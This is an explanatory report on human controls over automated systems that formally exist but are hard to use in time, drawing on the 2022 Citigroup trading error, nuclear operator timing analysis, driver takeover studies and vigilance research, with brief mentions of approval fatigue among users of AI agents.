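# Human controls over automated systems that meet the rules but are hard to use in time, and who answers when they fail

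## What it means for a control to exist but be unusable

Most automated systems give a person some way to intervene, such as a stop button on a factory robot, a brake pedal that disengages a car's cruise control, or a window where a clerk confirms a payment. The operator is the person who supervises the system and steps in when needed, whether a driver, a pilot, a plant controller or the user of an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). A control function is anything that lets the operator stop, override, correct, approve or take over from the automation. Laws, technical standards and company policies often require one.

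A control can work when an inspector tests it and still be of little use to an operator who has seconds to act. The warning may come late or appear among hundreds of others, the screen may be misleading, or the system may respond too slowly. Researchers have studied such failures for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, and the spread of AI has revived interest in them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

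### Citigroup's trading error of May 2022

Two UK regulators reconstructed a mistake at a subsidiary of the bank Citigroup almost minute by minute, so it is unusually well documented. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

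On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader meant to sell US$58 million of European shares. A tool for breaking a share index into its component stocks was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the firm's order system. The form had separate fields for the order's value in dollars and the number of index units, and the trader entered 58 million in the units field. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this created an order for 349 stocks worth US$444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended size. The trader then checked a field that normally displayed the order's total value. The data feed behind it had failed and the system had substituted a price of minus one, so the field read −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected except for the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen displayed the true total.

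At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings in a single list, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without reading the rest. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which no trader could override, and these stopped US$248 billion of the order. The others were soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss. One soft block concerned the order's total value, which would have exposed the mistake, but it was at the bottom of the list and showed no amount because market data was missing. The trader overrode the soft blocks. A second window then displayed the value of the remaining order, about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

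That last click is harder to blame on bad layout, because the number was visible. Habit may have played a part. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader had told the firm that the limit warnings appeared often because of problems with market data and prices. In August of that year, internal auditors had also found that nobody in the region was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

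An algorithm began selling in slices at 08:56:40 and would have spread the sales over the day. Automatic checks suspended a large part of the order. Two teams responsible for monitoring trades in real time did not alert the trader. One was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate 284 alerts. The other relied on software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension notices. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check a colleague's booking and noticed a large, fast-growing position in European shares that should not have been there. The trader returned to the order system, found the error and, "after several attempts", cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then the firm had sold US$1.4 billion of shares. It lost US$48 million, and a broad index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales.

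After 30 per cent discounts for settling, the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA, which also examined four years of earlier weaknesses, fined it £33,880,000. The FCA found the warning window "poorly designed", and the PRA found that traders could easily click through it. The case shows that a control can exist without being usable, but not that such a control passes inspection, because the regulators found these controls deficient and the firm in breach of rules that require effective ones.

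Both regulators gave the most weight to the lack of a hard block on the total value of an order, rather than to the window. A block like the one Citigroup's New York desk had used since 2013 would have cancelled the entire order before any shares traded. The firm added one eleven days after the error. Sometimes the best way to fix an unusable control is to add a limit that works without an operator.

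### Kinds of control function

Control functions differ in what they ask of the operator, and a design that suits one can be useless for another.

| Control function | What the operator does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the system | Pressing the red button at the foot of an escalator |
| Override | Replaces or cancels what the automation is doing | Pressing the accelerator to go faster than cruise control would |
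| Takeover | Receives control from the automation | Steering by hand after a parking assistant gives up halfway into a space |
| Veto | Cancels an action within a limited period, the veto window, after which the system carries it out | Dismissing a smartwatch's countdown before it calls an ambulance |
| Approval | Answers a request to confirm an action, the approval prompt, before the system performs it | Confirming a transfer in a banking app |
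| Fallback operation | Works in a reduced or manual way once the automation has failed or stopped | Releasing the motor of a garage door and lifting the door by hand |

A veto and an approval prompt look alike on a screen, but if the operator does nothing, the action goes ahead under a veto and waits under an approval prompt. An approval prompt therefore does not require the operator to act in time to stop the action, but it can lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this happening to users of AI agents who approve one prompt after another to keep the work moving. At Citigroup, the "OK" answered an approval prompt, and the cancellation at 09:10:30 was a stop. "Override soft warnings" was an override, but it removed a protection and let the hazard through,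 so more power to override does not always mean more safety.

### Usability and formal compliance

A machine can have a control that people can't use, because usability depends on the person and the moment as well as the machine. Part 11 of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published and then reviewed and confirmed in 2023, defines usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which they reach the goals. Efficiency is the results relative to the resources used, such as time and effort. The context covers the users, their tasks, their equipment and their surroundings, including the organisation they work in.

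Usability is therefore, in the standard's words, "not an attribute of a product". A trained technician standing next to the stop button on an assembly line can use it well, but a new worker at the far end, wearing ear protection and unaware that the button exists, cannot use the same button. Likewise, the Citigroup window was highly efficient for getting an order out, which took one click, but ineffective for catching a wrong order, at least for that trader on that morning with that data feed down.

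Formal compliance means meeting the wording of a law, standard or certification requirement, whether or not the control works in practice. An inspector can verify that a button is there, has the right label and cuts the power when pressed. But the inspector is rested, knows which button to press and expects to press it, so the inspection shows very little about how usable the button is.

The ISO definition still needs an addition for emergencies, because it sets no deadline. It treats time as a resource to be used sparingly in proportion to the result, but an operator facing a collision has only a fixed amount of it. ISO also lists avoiding harm as an outcome of use separate from usability. Combining the two, a control is usable in time if its actual operators, in realistic conditions, can operate it correctly before harm occurs. Whether a control meets this test depends partly on how fast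 the danger develops, so a clumsy control may pass when operators have an hour, and even an elegant one may fail when they have two seconds.

ISO uses the term "use error", which includes a user's inability to complete a task, and avoids "user error" because that phrase implies the user is responsible.

### What automation leaves to the operator

Engineers call the usual arrangement supervisory control. The operator acts on the process through a computer, which reads the sensors and controls the valves, wheels or orders. The operator plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, diagnoses faults, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. Intervention may take up only a few minutes of a year's work.

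*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this division of labour works against the operator. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and nobody may have given them much thought. The operator usually still has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes both duties harder.

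Taking over requires practised skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent long enough watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators are called to take over when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, so they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment.

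Operators also lose track of the current situation. In manual plants, they would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has been watching passively and must act quickly doesn't have that time, so they act on minimal information.

Bainbridge called monitoring an impossible task when engineers have installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. No person can check such a computer's decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may have no better basis for that judgement than the computer had.

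Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Manual shutdown is enough if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge accepted only a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures that develop at speeds between these extremes, responses practised on a realistic simulator can give the operator more time. The last irony is therefore that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

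Bainbridge drew the argument from earlier studies, mostly of process plants and flight decks, and did not test it with an experiment. It does not prove that operators always fail. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) review the research on both sides in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They cite studies in which operators did catch errors by automated systems, and call the overall results mixed. The evidence on AI agents is newer. Mitchell and colleagues think the same irony applies, and cite early research on software developers who supervise coding agents and grow distant from the code they have to review.

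### The five steps of an intervention

An intervention follows the same steps whatever the control does. The operator notices that something is wrong, understands what the automation is doing, decides whether to intervene and operates the control. Then the system responds.

Because the steps come one after another, their delays add up, and a failure at any of them defeats the intervention. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others. The intervention then succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Perfecting the control, so that the operator never fails at the fourth step, raises this only to 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Real steps are not independent, since an operator who has misread the situation is also more likely to reach for the wrong control, but the example explains why improving the control alone often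 helps less than expected.

The Citigroup trader went through the sequence twice. The first time, at 08:56, it broke down near the beginning. The warnings appeared on the screen, but the trader did not take in what they meant, and the one field the trader checked confirmed a false belief. "Cancel all" was one click away and would have worked. The second time, the trader noticed the problem at 09:07, after more than ten of the nearly fourteen minutes of selling had passed. Finding the error and cancelling the order, which took several attempts, used the remaining three and a half minutes. A quicker cancel command could have saved only part of those three and a half minutes. Loss of skill is just one of several ways the sequence can fail, since this trader handled orders routinely and does not fit Bainbridge's picture of an operator out of practice.

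### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, asked what has to be true of a person for their oversight to be effective. They take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The first is causal power, meaning that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that an admissions officer can disregard the ranking. A broken stop button, or a decision that the organisation ignores by default, gives the overseer no causal power. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options" and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a production line for no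 reason.

The second condition, epistemic access, means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. The third, self-control, means that the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can remove it, as can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. On this account, a worker who hits the stop button by reflex when a robot is about to injure a colleague still has self-control. Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. An employee who has to file a report after every override may leave a wrong output alone for fear of having no good explanation.

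The conditions correspond roughly to the five steps. Noticing and understanding depend on epistemic access, deciding depends on self-control and intentions, and the last two steps depend on causal power. Oversight is ineffective if any one condition is missing. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. They knew the subject matter. Many still tried to go through the answers one by one, found this ineffective and frustrating, and asked for more information about how the system arrived at its marks.

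Sterz and colleagues also claim that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On this view, an operator who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm was not morally responsible for preventing it, even if people blame the operator anyway, as they do in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as an account of legal responsibility, which varies between areas of law.

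They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much of it a given situation requires. Time affects effectiveness more directly than their list suggests. A few seconds' warning may be too short for the operator to learn what is wrong, which weakens epistemic access. If an override is available only for a split second, the operator may be unable to press the button and so have no causal power over the outcome, even though the button is there and works.

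## The time an operator has and the time an operator needs

A control is usable in time only if the time required to intervene is no longer than the time available. The time available runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment at which a completed intervention still prevents harm. The time required is the combined length of the five steps of an intervention, including the system's response.

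It is easy to underestimate the time an operator needs by counting only until the operator acts. A car takes time to slow down after the driver presses the brake, and in a nuclear plant the delay can be much longer. Operators can start cooling a reactor fairly quickly, but temperature and pressure take far longer to reach a safe level because there are limits on how fast the plant may cool. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells analysts to count that whole period when they use its *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), a method for estimating how likely operators are to fail.

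The time available also depends on when the count starts. Analysts using IDHEAS-ECA estimate how long the plant would take to reach a dangerous state if nobody intervened, then subtract the time that passes before the operators receive and acknowledge the cue to act. A late alarm therefore shortens the time available. It would be equally correct to count the delay as part of noticing instead of subtracting it, but it would be a mistake to do neither.

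Some harms have no sharp deadline. Citigroup's loss grew with every batch of shares it sold, so stopping even a minute sooner would have reduced it. Comparing the time an operator has with the time they need works best where there is a point of no return, as in a collision or a reactor running out of cooling water.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car asks its drivers to take over. The times they require follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve and the times themselves have a long tail of slow responses. The median is 5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. The share of drivers who miss a limit of *t* seconds is

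P(time required > *t*) = 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/5) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Drivers in this example need an average of 5.7 seconds, but 25 per cent miss a 7-second limit and about 8 per cent miss a 10-second limit. If distraction raises the median by two seconds, to 7 seconds, about 24 per cent miss the 10-second limit, three times as many as before.

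The time available also varies. A car may detect one obstacle from far away and another only as it comes round a bend. If 10 seconds is the median time available rather than a fixed limit, with a log standard deviation of 0.3, the share of drivers who run out of time rises from 8 to about 12 per cent. Some slow drivers now have enough time, but a larger number of fairly quick drivers have too little.

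An NRC example shows how much depends on these rare combinations. Half of the crews finish an action within 20 minutes, and 95 per cent within 24. The median time available is 30 minutes and its 95th percentile is 35, so a typical crew has ten minutes to spare. If both times are lognormal, the crew runs out of time in about 2.9 cases per 1,000. If the analyst treats the time available as exactly 30 minutes, the figure falls to 0.13 per 1,000, because the calculation leaves out cases where less time is available. If the time available instead follows a Weibull distribution, which in this case makes very short times more likely, the figure is 25 per 1,000. The highest result is about 190 times the lowest, although all three calculations use the same medians.

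*Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), reports that analysts collect times from walkthroughs, training records and interviews, then typically reduce them to a mean, a maximum or a 95th percentile. Using a single number can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions. The NRC's software for IDHEAS-ECA accepts a single number for the time available but not for the time required, and the guidance warns that using one will make the result too low.

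### Running out of time and making a mistake

An operator can also fail with plenty of time left, by misreading a gauge or closing the wrong valve. IDHEAS-ECA therefore calculates the probability of failure as

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

where Pt is the probability that time runs out and Pc is the probability of an error even with enough time. The operator succeeds only by avoiding both, so the formula multiplies the two chances of success and subtracts the product from one.

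To estimate Pc, the analyst breaks the action into critical tasks, which must all succeed for the action to succeed. Each task may require detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. The first four match the operator's part of the five steps of an intervention. The analyst then assesses 20 factors that affect performance, such as training, staffing, noise, fatigue and display design, and combines them with data on human error to estimate the probability of each way of failing.

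In the invented driving example, let Pc be 5 per cent. With a median of 5 seconds and a fixed limit of 10, Pt is about 8 per cent and the total probability of failure is about 13 per cent. For the distracted drivers, Pt is 24 per cent and the total is about 28 per cent. A display that removed every error would still leave the distracted drivers failing 24 per cent of the time, unless it also made them faster. A designer can compare Pc and Pt to decide whether to work on clarity or on speed.

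Multiplying the two terms treats them as independent, but an operator who hurries is less likely to run out of time and may be more likely to make a mistake. IDHEAS-ECA partly allows for this by including time pressure and stress among the 20 factors used to estimate Pc.

The method's advice on the time required is based on measurements. PNNL fitted several distributions to completion times for operator actions and found that the lognormal fitted best. For actions inside control rooms, it put the log standard deviation at 0.28, so a crew at the 95th percentile takes about 1.6 times as long as the median crew. The NRC warns that this figure may be too optimistic for work elsewhere in the plant, where times could vary more. If the drivers in the invented example varied as little as these crews, with the same median time as before, fewer than 1 per cent would miss the 10-second limit, rather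 than 8 per cent.

Nuclear analysts usually deal in minutes or hours, but the arithmetic also applies to shorter periods. NRC staff have applied the same calculation to a scenario in a confined space with 60 seconds available. Obtaining reliable inputs is harder. The NRC funded PNNL to question experts about good practice in estimating the time available and the time needed. The IDHEAS-ECA guidance notes that benchmark studies traced many of the differences between analysts to how they had described the situation before calculating anything.

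### Showing that a crew can do it in time

US fire protection rules require nuclear plants to keep at least one set of the equipment needed for a safe shutdown free of fire damage. Where duplicate sets share a fire area, one option is to separate them with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. Some plants have asked for exemptions, proposing instead to send operators out of the control room to work valves and breakers by hand. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NRC, 2007) explains how NRC staff should judge such proposals.

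Under the guidance, an action is feasible if operators can perform it within the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts, or a company that films one successful emergency stop, has shown only that the action is feasible.

To determine whether an action is feasible, the plant draws up a timeline that starts at the first indication of a fire. The crew then confirms the fire and finds its location, collects procedures and tools, walks to the equipment, performs the action and checks that it has worked. The plant measures these times in a demonstration. It separately calculates when the action would be too late, taking into account how quickly the fire might grow and damage equipment. The action is feasible if the crew would finish before then.

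To be reliable, an action needs more time than it took in the demonstration. The NRC calls this extra time a time margin. A demonstration takes place without a fire, so it leaves out smoke, shouting, hoses across the corridor and water on the floor. Operators may only pretend to turn a valve because the reactor is running. In a real fire, a door may be locked or a handwheel may be stiff. People also differ in strength, how they react to smoke and how comfortable they are in breathing apparatus. The demonstrated time plus the margin must fit within the time available.

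In 2004 the NRC asked a panel of six experts how large the margin should be. In one scenario, two operators went to separate rooms and switched the plant from one cooling system to another, which took 24 minutes in an assumed demonstration. The panel members' estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. They disagreed most about the time needed to close one valve, which was 4 minutes in the demonstration and 5 to 14 in their estimates. After working through several scenarios and allowing time for operators to correct their own mistakes, the panel agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time, or at least 48 minutes for a 24-minute action.

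The factor never became a requirement. The NRC abandoned the rule it was meant for and kept the exercise in the guidance as an illustration. A fixed factor also covers fewer people when response times vary more. In the invented driving example, doubling the median gives 10 seconds, and 8 per cent of drivers need longer. With the spread that PNNL found in control rooms, fewer than 1 per cent of operators would need more than double the median. Judging whether a factor of two is enough therefore requires evidence of how much response times vary.

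The panel also warned plants against choosing their most recently trained crew and letting it prepare for the demonstration. If the demonstration crew is unusually fast, even a large margin may only raise the estimate to the time an ordinary crew needs.

### Standard response times

Designers often need a figure for operator response time before there is a crew to test. *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), an edition of the American Nuclear Society (ANS) standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets minimum response times for designers to allow before relying on an operator.

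*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) sets out how much time the standard allows operators. For diagnosis, they get 5 minutes if the event is expected at least once in ten years of a reactor's operation, 10 minutes if it is expected between once in ten and once in a hundred years, and 20 minutes if it is rarer. They then get 1, 3 or 5 minutes respectively to act, plus a minute for each separate manipulation, so a response with one manipulation gets 7, 14 or 26 minutes in total. The rarest events get the most time, which fits Bainbridge's point that operators have least practice at what matters most. According to the paper, the intervals are based on simulator measurements and are estimates at the 95 per cent level rather than averages.

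Assuming that operators respond earlier also makes the calculated consequences less severe and the safety margin look larger, even though the plant and its operators have not changed. Korean safety analyses assumed that operators would do nothing for the first 30 minutes of such events. Lee and colleagues, who worked for a Korean company that designs nuclear plants, called this too cautious and argued for the shorter times in the standard. They gave the example of a break in a pipe that carries water away from the reactor's cooling system. Korean analysts assumed that operators would start to deal with it after 30 minutes, while the NRC had accepted 10 minutes for the American plant on which the Korean design was based.

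In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, opposed relying on the standard to settle which operator actions plants should automate, because the technical basis for the times was not available for review, according to the committee's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). In 2000 the committee still wanted to see an evaluation before the NRC endorsed the standard. The ANS has since replaced the 1994 edition with *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which covers how to calculate, validate and track the times for a plant's own time-limited actions. The ANS reaffirmed that edition in October 2024.

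The question of what to automate had been open since 1978. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, staff assumed in 1982 that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful early phase of an accident and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. They estimated that new criteria and equipment would cost about $72 million and acknowledged very large uncertainties. The NRC eventually closed the issue without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. That is reasonable where operators have minutes to act, but training helps much less where they have less time than even a skilled person needs.

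Companies that run nuclear plants can also make an action look feasible by changing the assumptions. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes two such cases. In one, the company running the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota found that an emergency water intake could not supply enough water after an earthquake when the river was low. It proposed having staff shut off less important uses of cooling water. To give them time, it assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would remain usable for at least an hour after one. The NRC took enforcement action, in part because nobody had previously evaluated that assumption.

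The Salem plant in New Jersey changed its procedure for switching emergency cooling to a new water source, which is partly automatic but includes more than ten manual steps. The new design assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes after a small pipe break. In the most demanding case, a valve would fail to close automatically and the crew would have to take extra steps. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the crew tests did not account for the extra work. The analysis also left out the time operators might need to correct their own mistakes. The NRC concluded that the plant lacked adequate evidence for the shorter time. Salem had underestimated the time required, while Prairie Island had overstated the time available, and either error makes a control look usable when it may not be. Boeing's assumptions about how quickly 737 MAX pilots would respond raise the same problem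 in aviation.

### How long drivers take

Drivers have far less time than reactor crews. Researchers have run many simulator experiments to measure how drivers take over from an automated car. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the participant reads or uses a tablet. The car then issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message, and the researchers time the participant's response.

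Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, gave distracted drivers either 5 or 7 seconds to take over before reaching an obstacle in their lane. Those with 5 seconds reacted faster but generally handled the situation worse, braking more and checking the traffic around them less often. The time a person needs is therefore not fixed. People speed up when they have to, partly by leaving out steps that make the manoeuvre safe. In the NRC's formula, this lowers Pt and raises Pc.

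Drivers take longer to resume control when there is no emergency, and their times vary more. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to resume control at 70 miles per hour when nothing dangerous was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Times ranged from about 2 seconds to almost 26. The slowest response came from a driver without a reading task, so banning reading would not have eliminated very slow responses.

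Some of those long takeover times reflect choice. A driver who sees no danger may finish a sentence and adjust the seat before taking the wheel. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 studies, whose mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds but ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

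Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and the standard deviation rose together, so conditions that slow the average driver also make drivers' times vary more. The same happens in the invented lognormal example, where distraction raises the median from 5 to 7 seconds and the standard deviation from about 3.0 to 4.2 seconds. A designer who adds only two seconds to the limit has not added enough, because the slower drivers need more than two extra seconds.

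Participants in these experiments may respond faster or slower than drivers on the road. They know they are in a study and often expect a takeover, which probably makes them faster than a commuter who has had dozens of uneventful trips. But they are in no physical danger, which may make them slower, since the findings on urgency suggest that many slow drivers would hurry if they saw a reason to.

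### Hands on the wheel and control of the car

Most takeover times end when the driver first touches the wheel, steers or brakes. This is easy to measure, but it only marks the start of manual driving, and the driver may take longer to drive well.

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) measured how quickly drivers took back control from an automated car and how well they then steered in *Is Take-Over Time All That Matters?*, a simulator study with 79 participants. Some drivers wrote an email, read the news or watched a video while the car drove, and a control group had no other task. The distractions made no difference to how quickly drivers put their hands back on the wheel and little or none to how soon they intervened. But those who had been reading or watching a video then strayed about 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane. Zeeb and colleagues suggested that people return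 their hands almost by reflex, while distraction impairs their grasp of the situation. A few centimetres would rarely cause a crash, and the situations were not critical. The result matters mainly because reaction times alone would have shown almost no effect of distraction.

Drivers can take much longer to regain good control of a car than to put their hands back on the wheel. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers steered more steadily when the change was predictable, but in both cases they needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. A driver who takes over in 3 seconds may therefore drive less well than usual for the next half-minute.

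A time limit therefore has to account for the task the driver must take over. If the driver only has to brake in a straight line, the time required may be close to the time to a first reaction. If the driver has to judge a gap in fast traffic and change lanes, the time required also includes working out where the surrounding cars are and how they are moving, so the time it takes to put hands on the wheel is a poor measure of it.

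### The 10-second transition demand

UN Regulation No. 157 sets international requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways and similar roads and allow the driver to stop watching the traffic. It came into force in 2021 for speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130. When the system issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, it keeps driving while it waits for the driver and must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may not normally begin until 10 seconds after the demand.

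The 10 seconds are thus the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to respond before starting the minimum-risk manoeuvre, and the regulation does not guarantee 10 seconds' notice of every danger. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve by itself. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once. For events it can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, it has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop in time if nobody responds. A car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and then needs about another 160 to stop at 4 metres per second squared, the strongest braking the manoeuvre normally aims for. At that speed, the system therefore has to issue the demand more than half a kilometre ahead.

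Judging by the experiments, 10 seconds is long enough for most drivers to take the wheel, but not all. It is longer than both median times in Eriksson and Stanton's study but much shorter than the slowest times. It is about a quarter of the time drivers in Merat and colleagues' study needed to settle in their lane.

The best defence of the limit is that a driver who misses it does not necessarily crash, because under the regulation the car then stops. In most of this section's examples, running out of time means harm. A longer limit would also bring diminishing returns. In the invented example with a median of 5 seconds, the limit would have to rise from 10 to 16 seconds before only 1 per cent of drivers missed it, and to more than 23 seconds before only one in 1,000 did. Someone who has fallen ill or is fast asleep might miss any limit. The car needs a fallback for those drivers anyway,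 and it can use the same one for drivers who are just slow.

However, a car that stops in a motorway lane is a dangerous obstacle for everyone behind it, and the danger grows with the speed of the traffic. The argument was easier to accept at 60 kilometres per hour, when the system operated mainly in congestion, than it is at 130.

The fallback also does nothing for a driver who responds in time and then drives badly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 8 per cent of drivers miss the limit and that one in 1,000 of the resulting stops leads to a crash. That makes 8 crashes per 100,000 transition demands. If one in 200 of the drivers who respond in time crashes while regaining control, that adds 460 more. The true rates may be very different, but the example shows that a limit can work well for drivers who do not respond while most of the risk lies with those who do. The regulation partly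 addresses this. When a driver takes hold of the wheel after a demand, the system has to confirm from signs such as the direction of gaze that the driver is attentive before it hands over control. However, it can detect where drivers are looking more easily than whether they understand what they see.

On balance, the 10-second limit is tolerable as a rule for how long the car should wait for the driver, provided the car can stop reasonably safely on that road. It is weak evidence that a driver can handle a difficult situation 10 seconds after looking up. It is no reassurance about ordinary driver-assistance systems, which drivers must supervise constantly and may have to correct without warning.

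### Ten seconds and thirty minutes

The gap between the times assumed for drivers and for reactor operators is striking.

| Setting | Time allowed | Multiple of 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Automated lane keeping, UN Regulation No. 157 | At least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop | 1 |
| Reactor event expected at least once in 10 years, ANS 1994 | 7 minutes | 42 |
| Reactor event expected between once in 10 and once in 100 years, ANS 1994 | 14 minutes | 84 |
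| Rarer reactor event, ANS 1994 | 26 minutes | 156 |
| Korean reactor safety analysis | 30 minutes | 180 |

*The ANS times are those that Lee and colleagues give for an action with one manipulation.*

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A reactor crew may have to find one fault among thousands of components, follow a written procedure and coordinate people in several rooms. A driver usually has to look at the road, steer and brake, which are familiar movements. The figures also have different uses. Designers use the nuclear times to determine how early the safety analysis may count on an operator, while the 10 seconds is how long the car waits before it acts alone.

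But the nuclear operators are also better prepared. They are on duty, train on simulators and work in teams with procedures for the event. The driver may be reading, may never have practised a takeover and has nobody to check the decision. Even so, the NRC's guidance on fires treats "tens of minutes, at most" as a relatively short time to have available, and the NRC expects much more rigorous analysis when the action is also complicated. If the time margin is too small, the plant may be unable to show by that method that the action is reliable, and it then has to protect the equipment in some other way.

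Car makers cannot give drivers half an hour to respond, because a car at motorway speed would travel more than 50 kilometres in that time. They can follow the nuclear industry's practice of testing the slower operators under poor conditions and adding a margin for what the test leaves out. If the resulting time is longer than a driver would have on the road, the car has to be able to reach a safe state without the driver.

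## Noticing trouble and understanding what the automation is doing

An intervention starts when the operator notices a cue, such as a light, a number on a screen or a change in engine sound. The operator then has to work out what the cue means. Someone who misses or misreads it may not reach for the control in time.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. Although they were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book on how crews cope with sudden changes in workload, describes what followed.

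Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to report each jump. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments reproduced it. The decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

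The share of signals people miss at the start matters as much as the later decline in detection. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports results from three laboratories where a signal appeared about every two minutes. At first, people detected between 67 and 85 per cent of the signals, so even when fresh they missed at least one in seven. An hour or two later, they detected between 50 and 75 per cent.

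Operators in a real control room may do worse than this because they may wait months for an emergency, and people detect a smaller share of signals, more slowly, when signals are rare. They may also do better, because a siren is much easier to notice than a pointer that skips a step. Detection does not always decline during a long watch. In some experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they still missed signals. In another, people who had practised a detection task over several hundred trials performed steadily throughout. That is encouraging for familiar alarms, but few operators get hundreds of chances to practise recognising a rare emergency.

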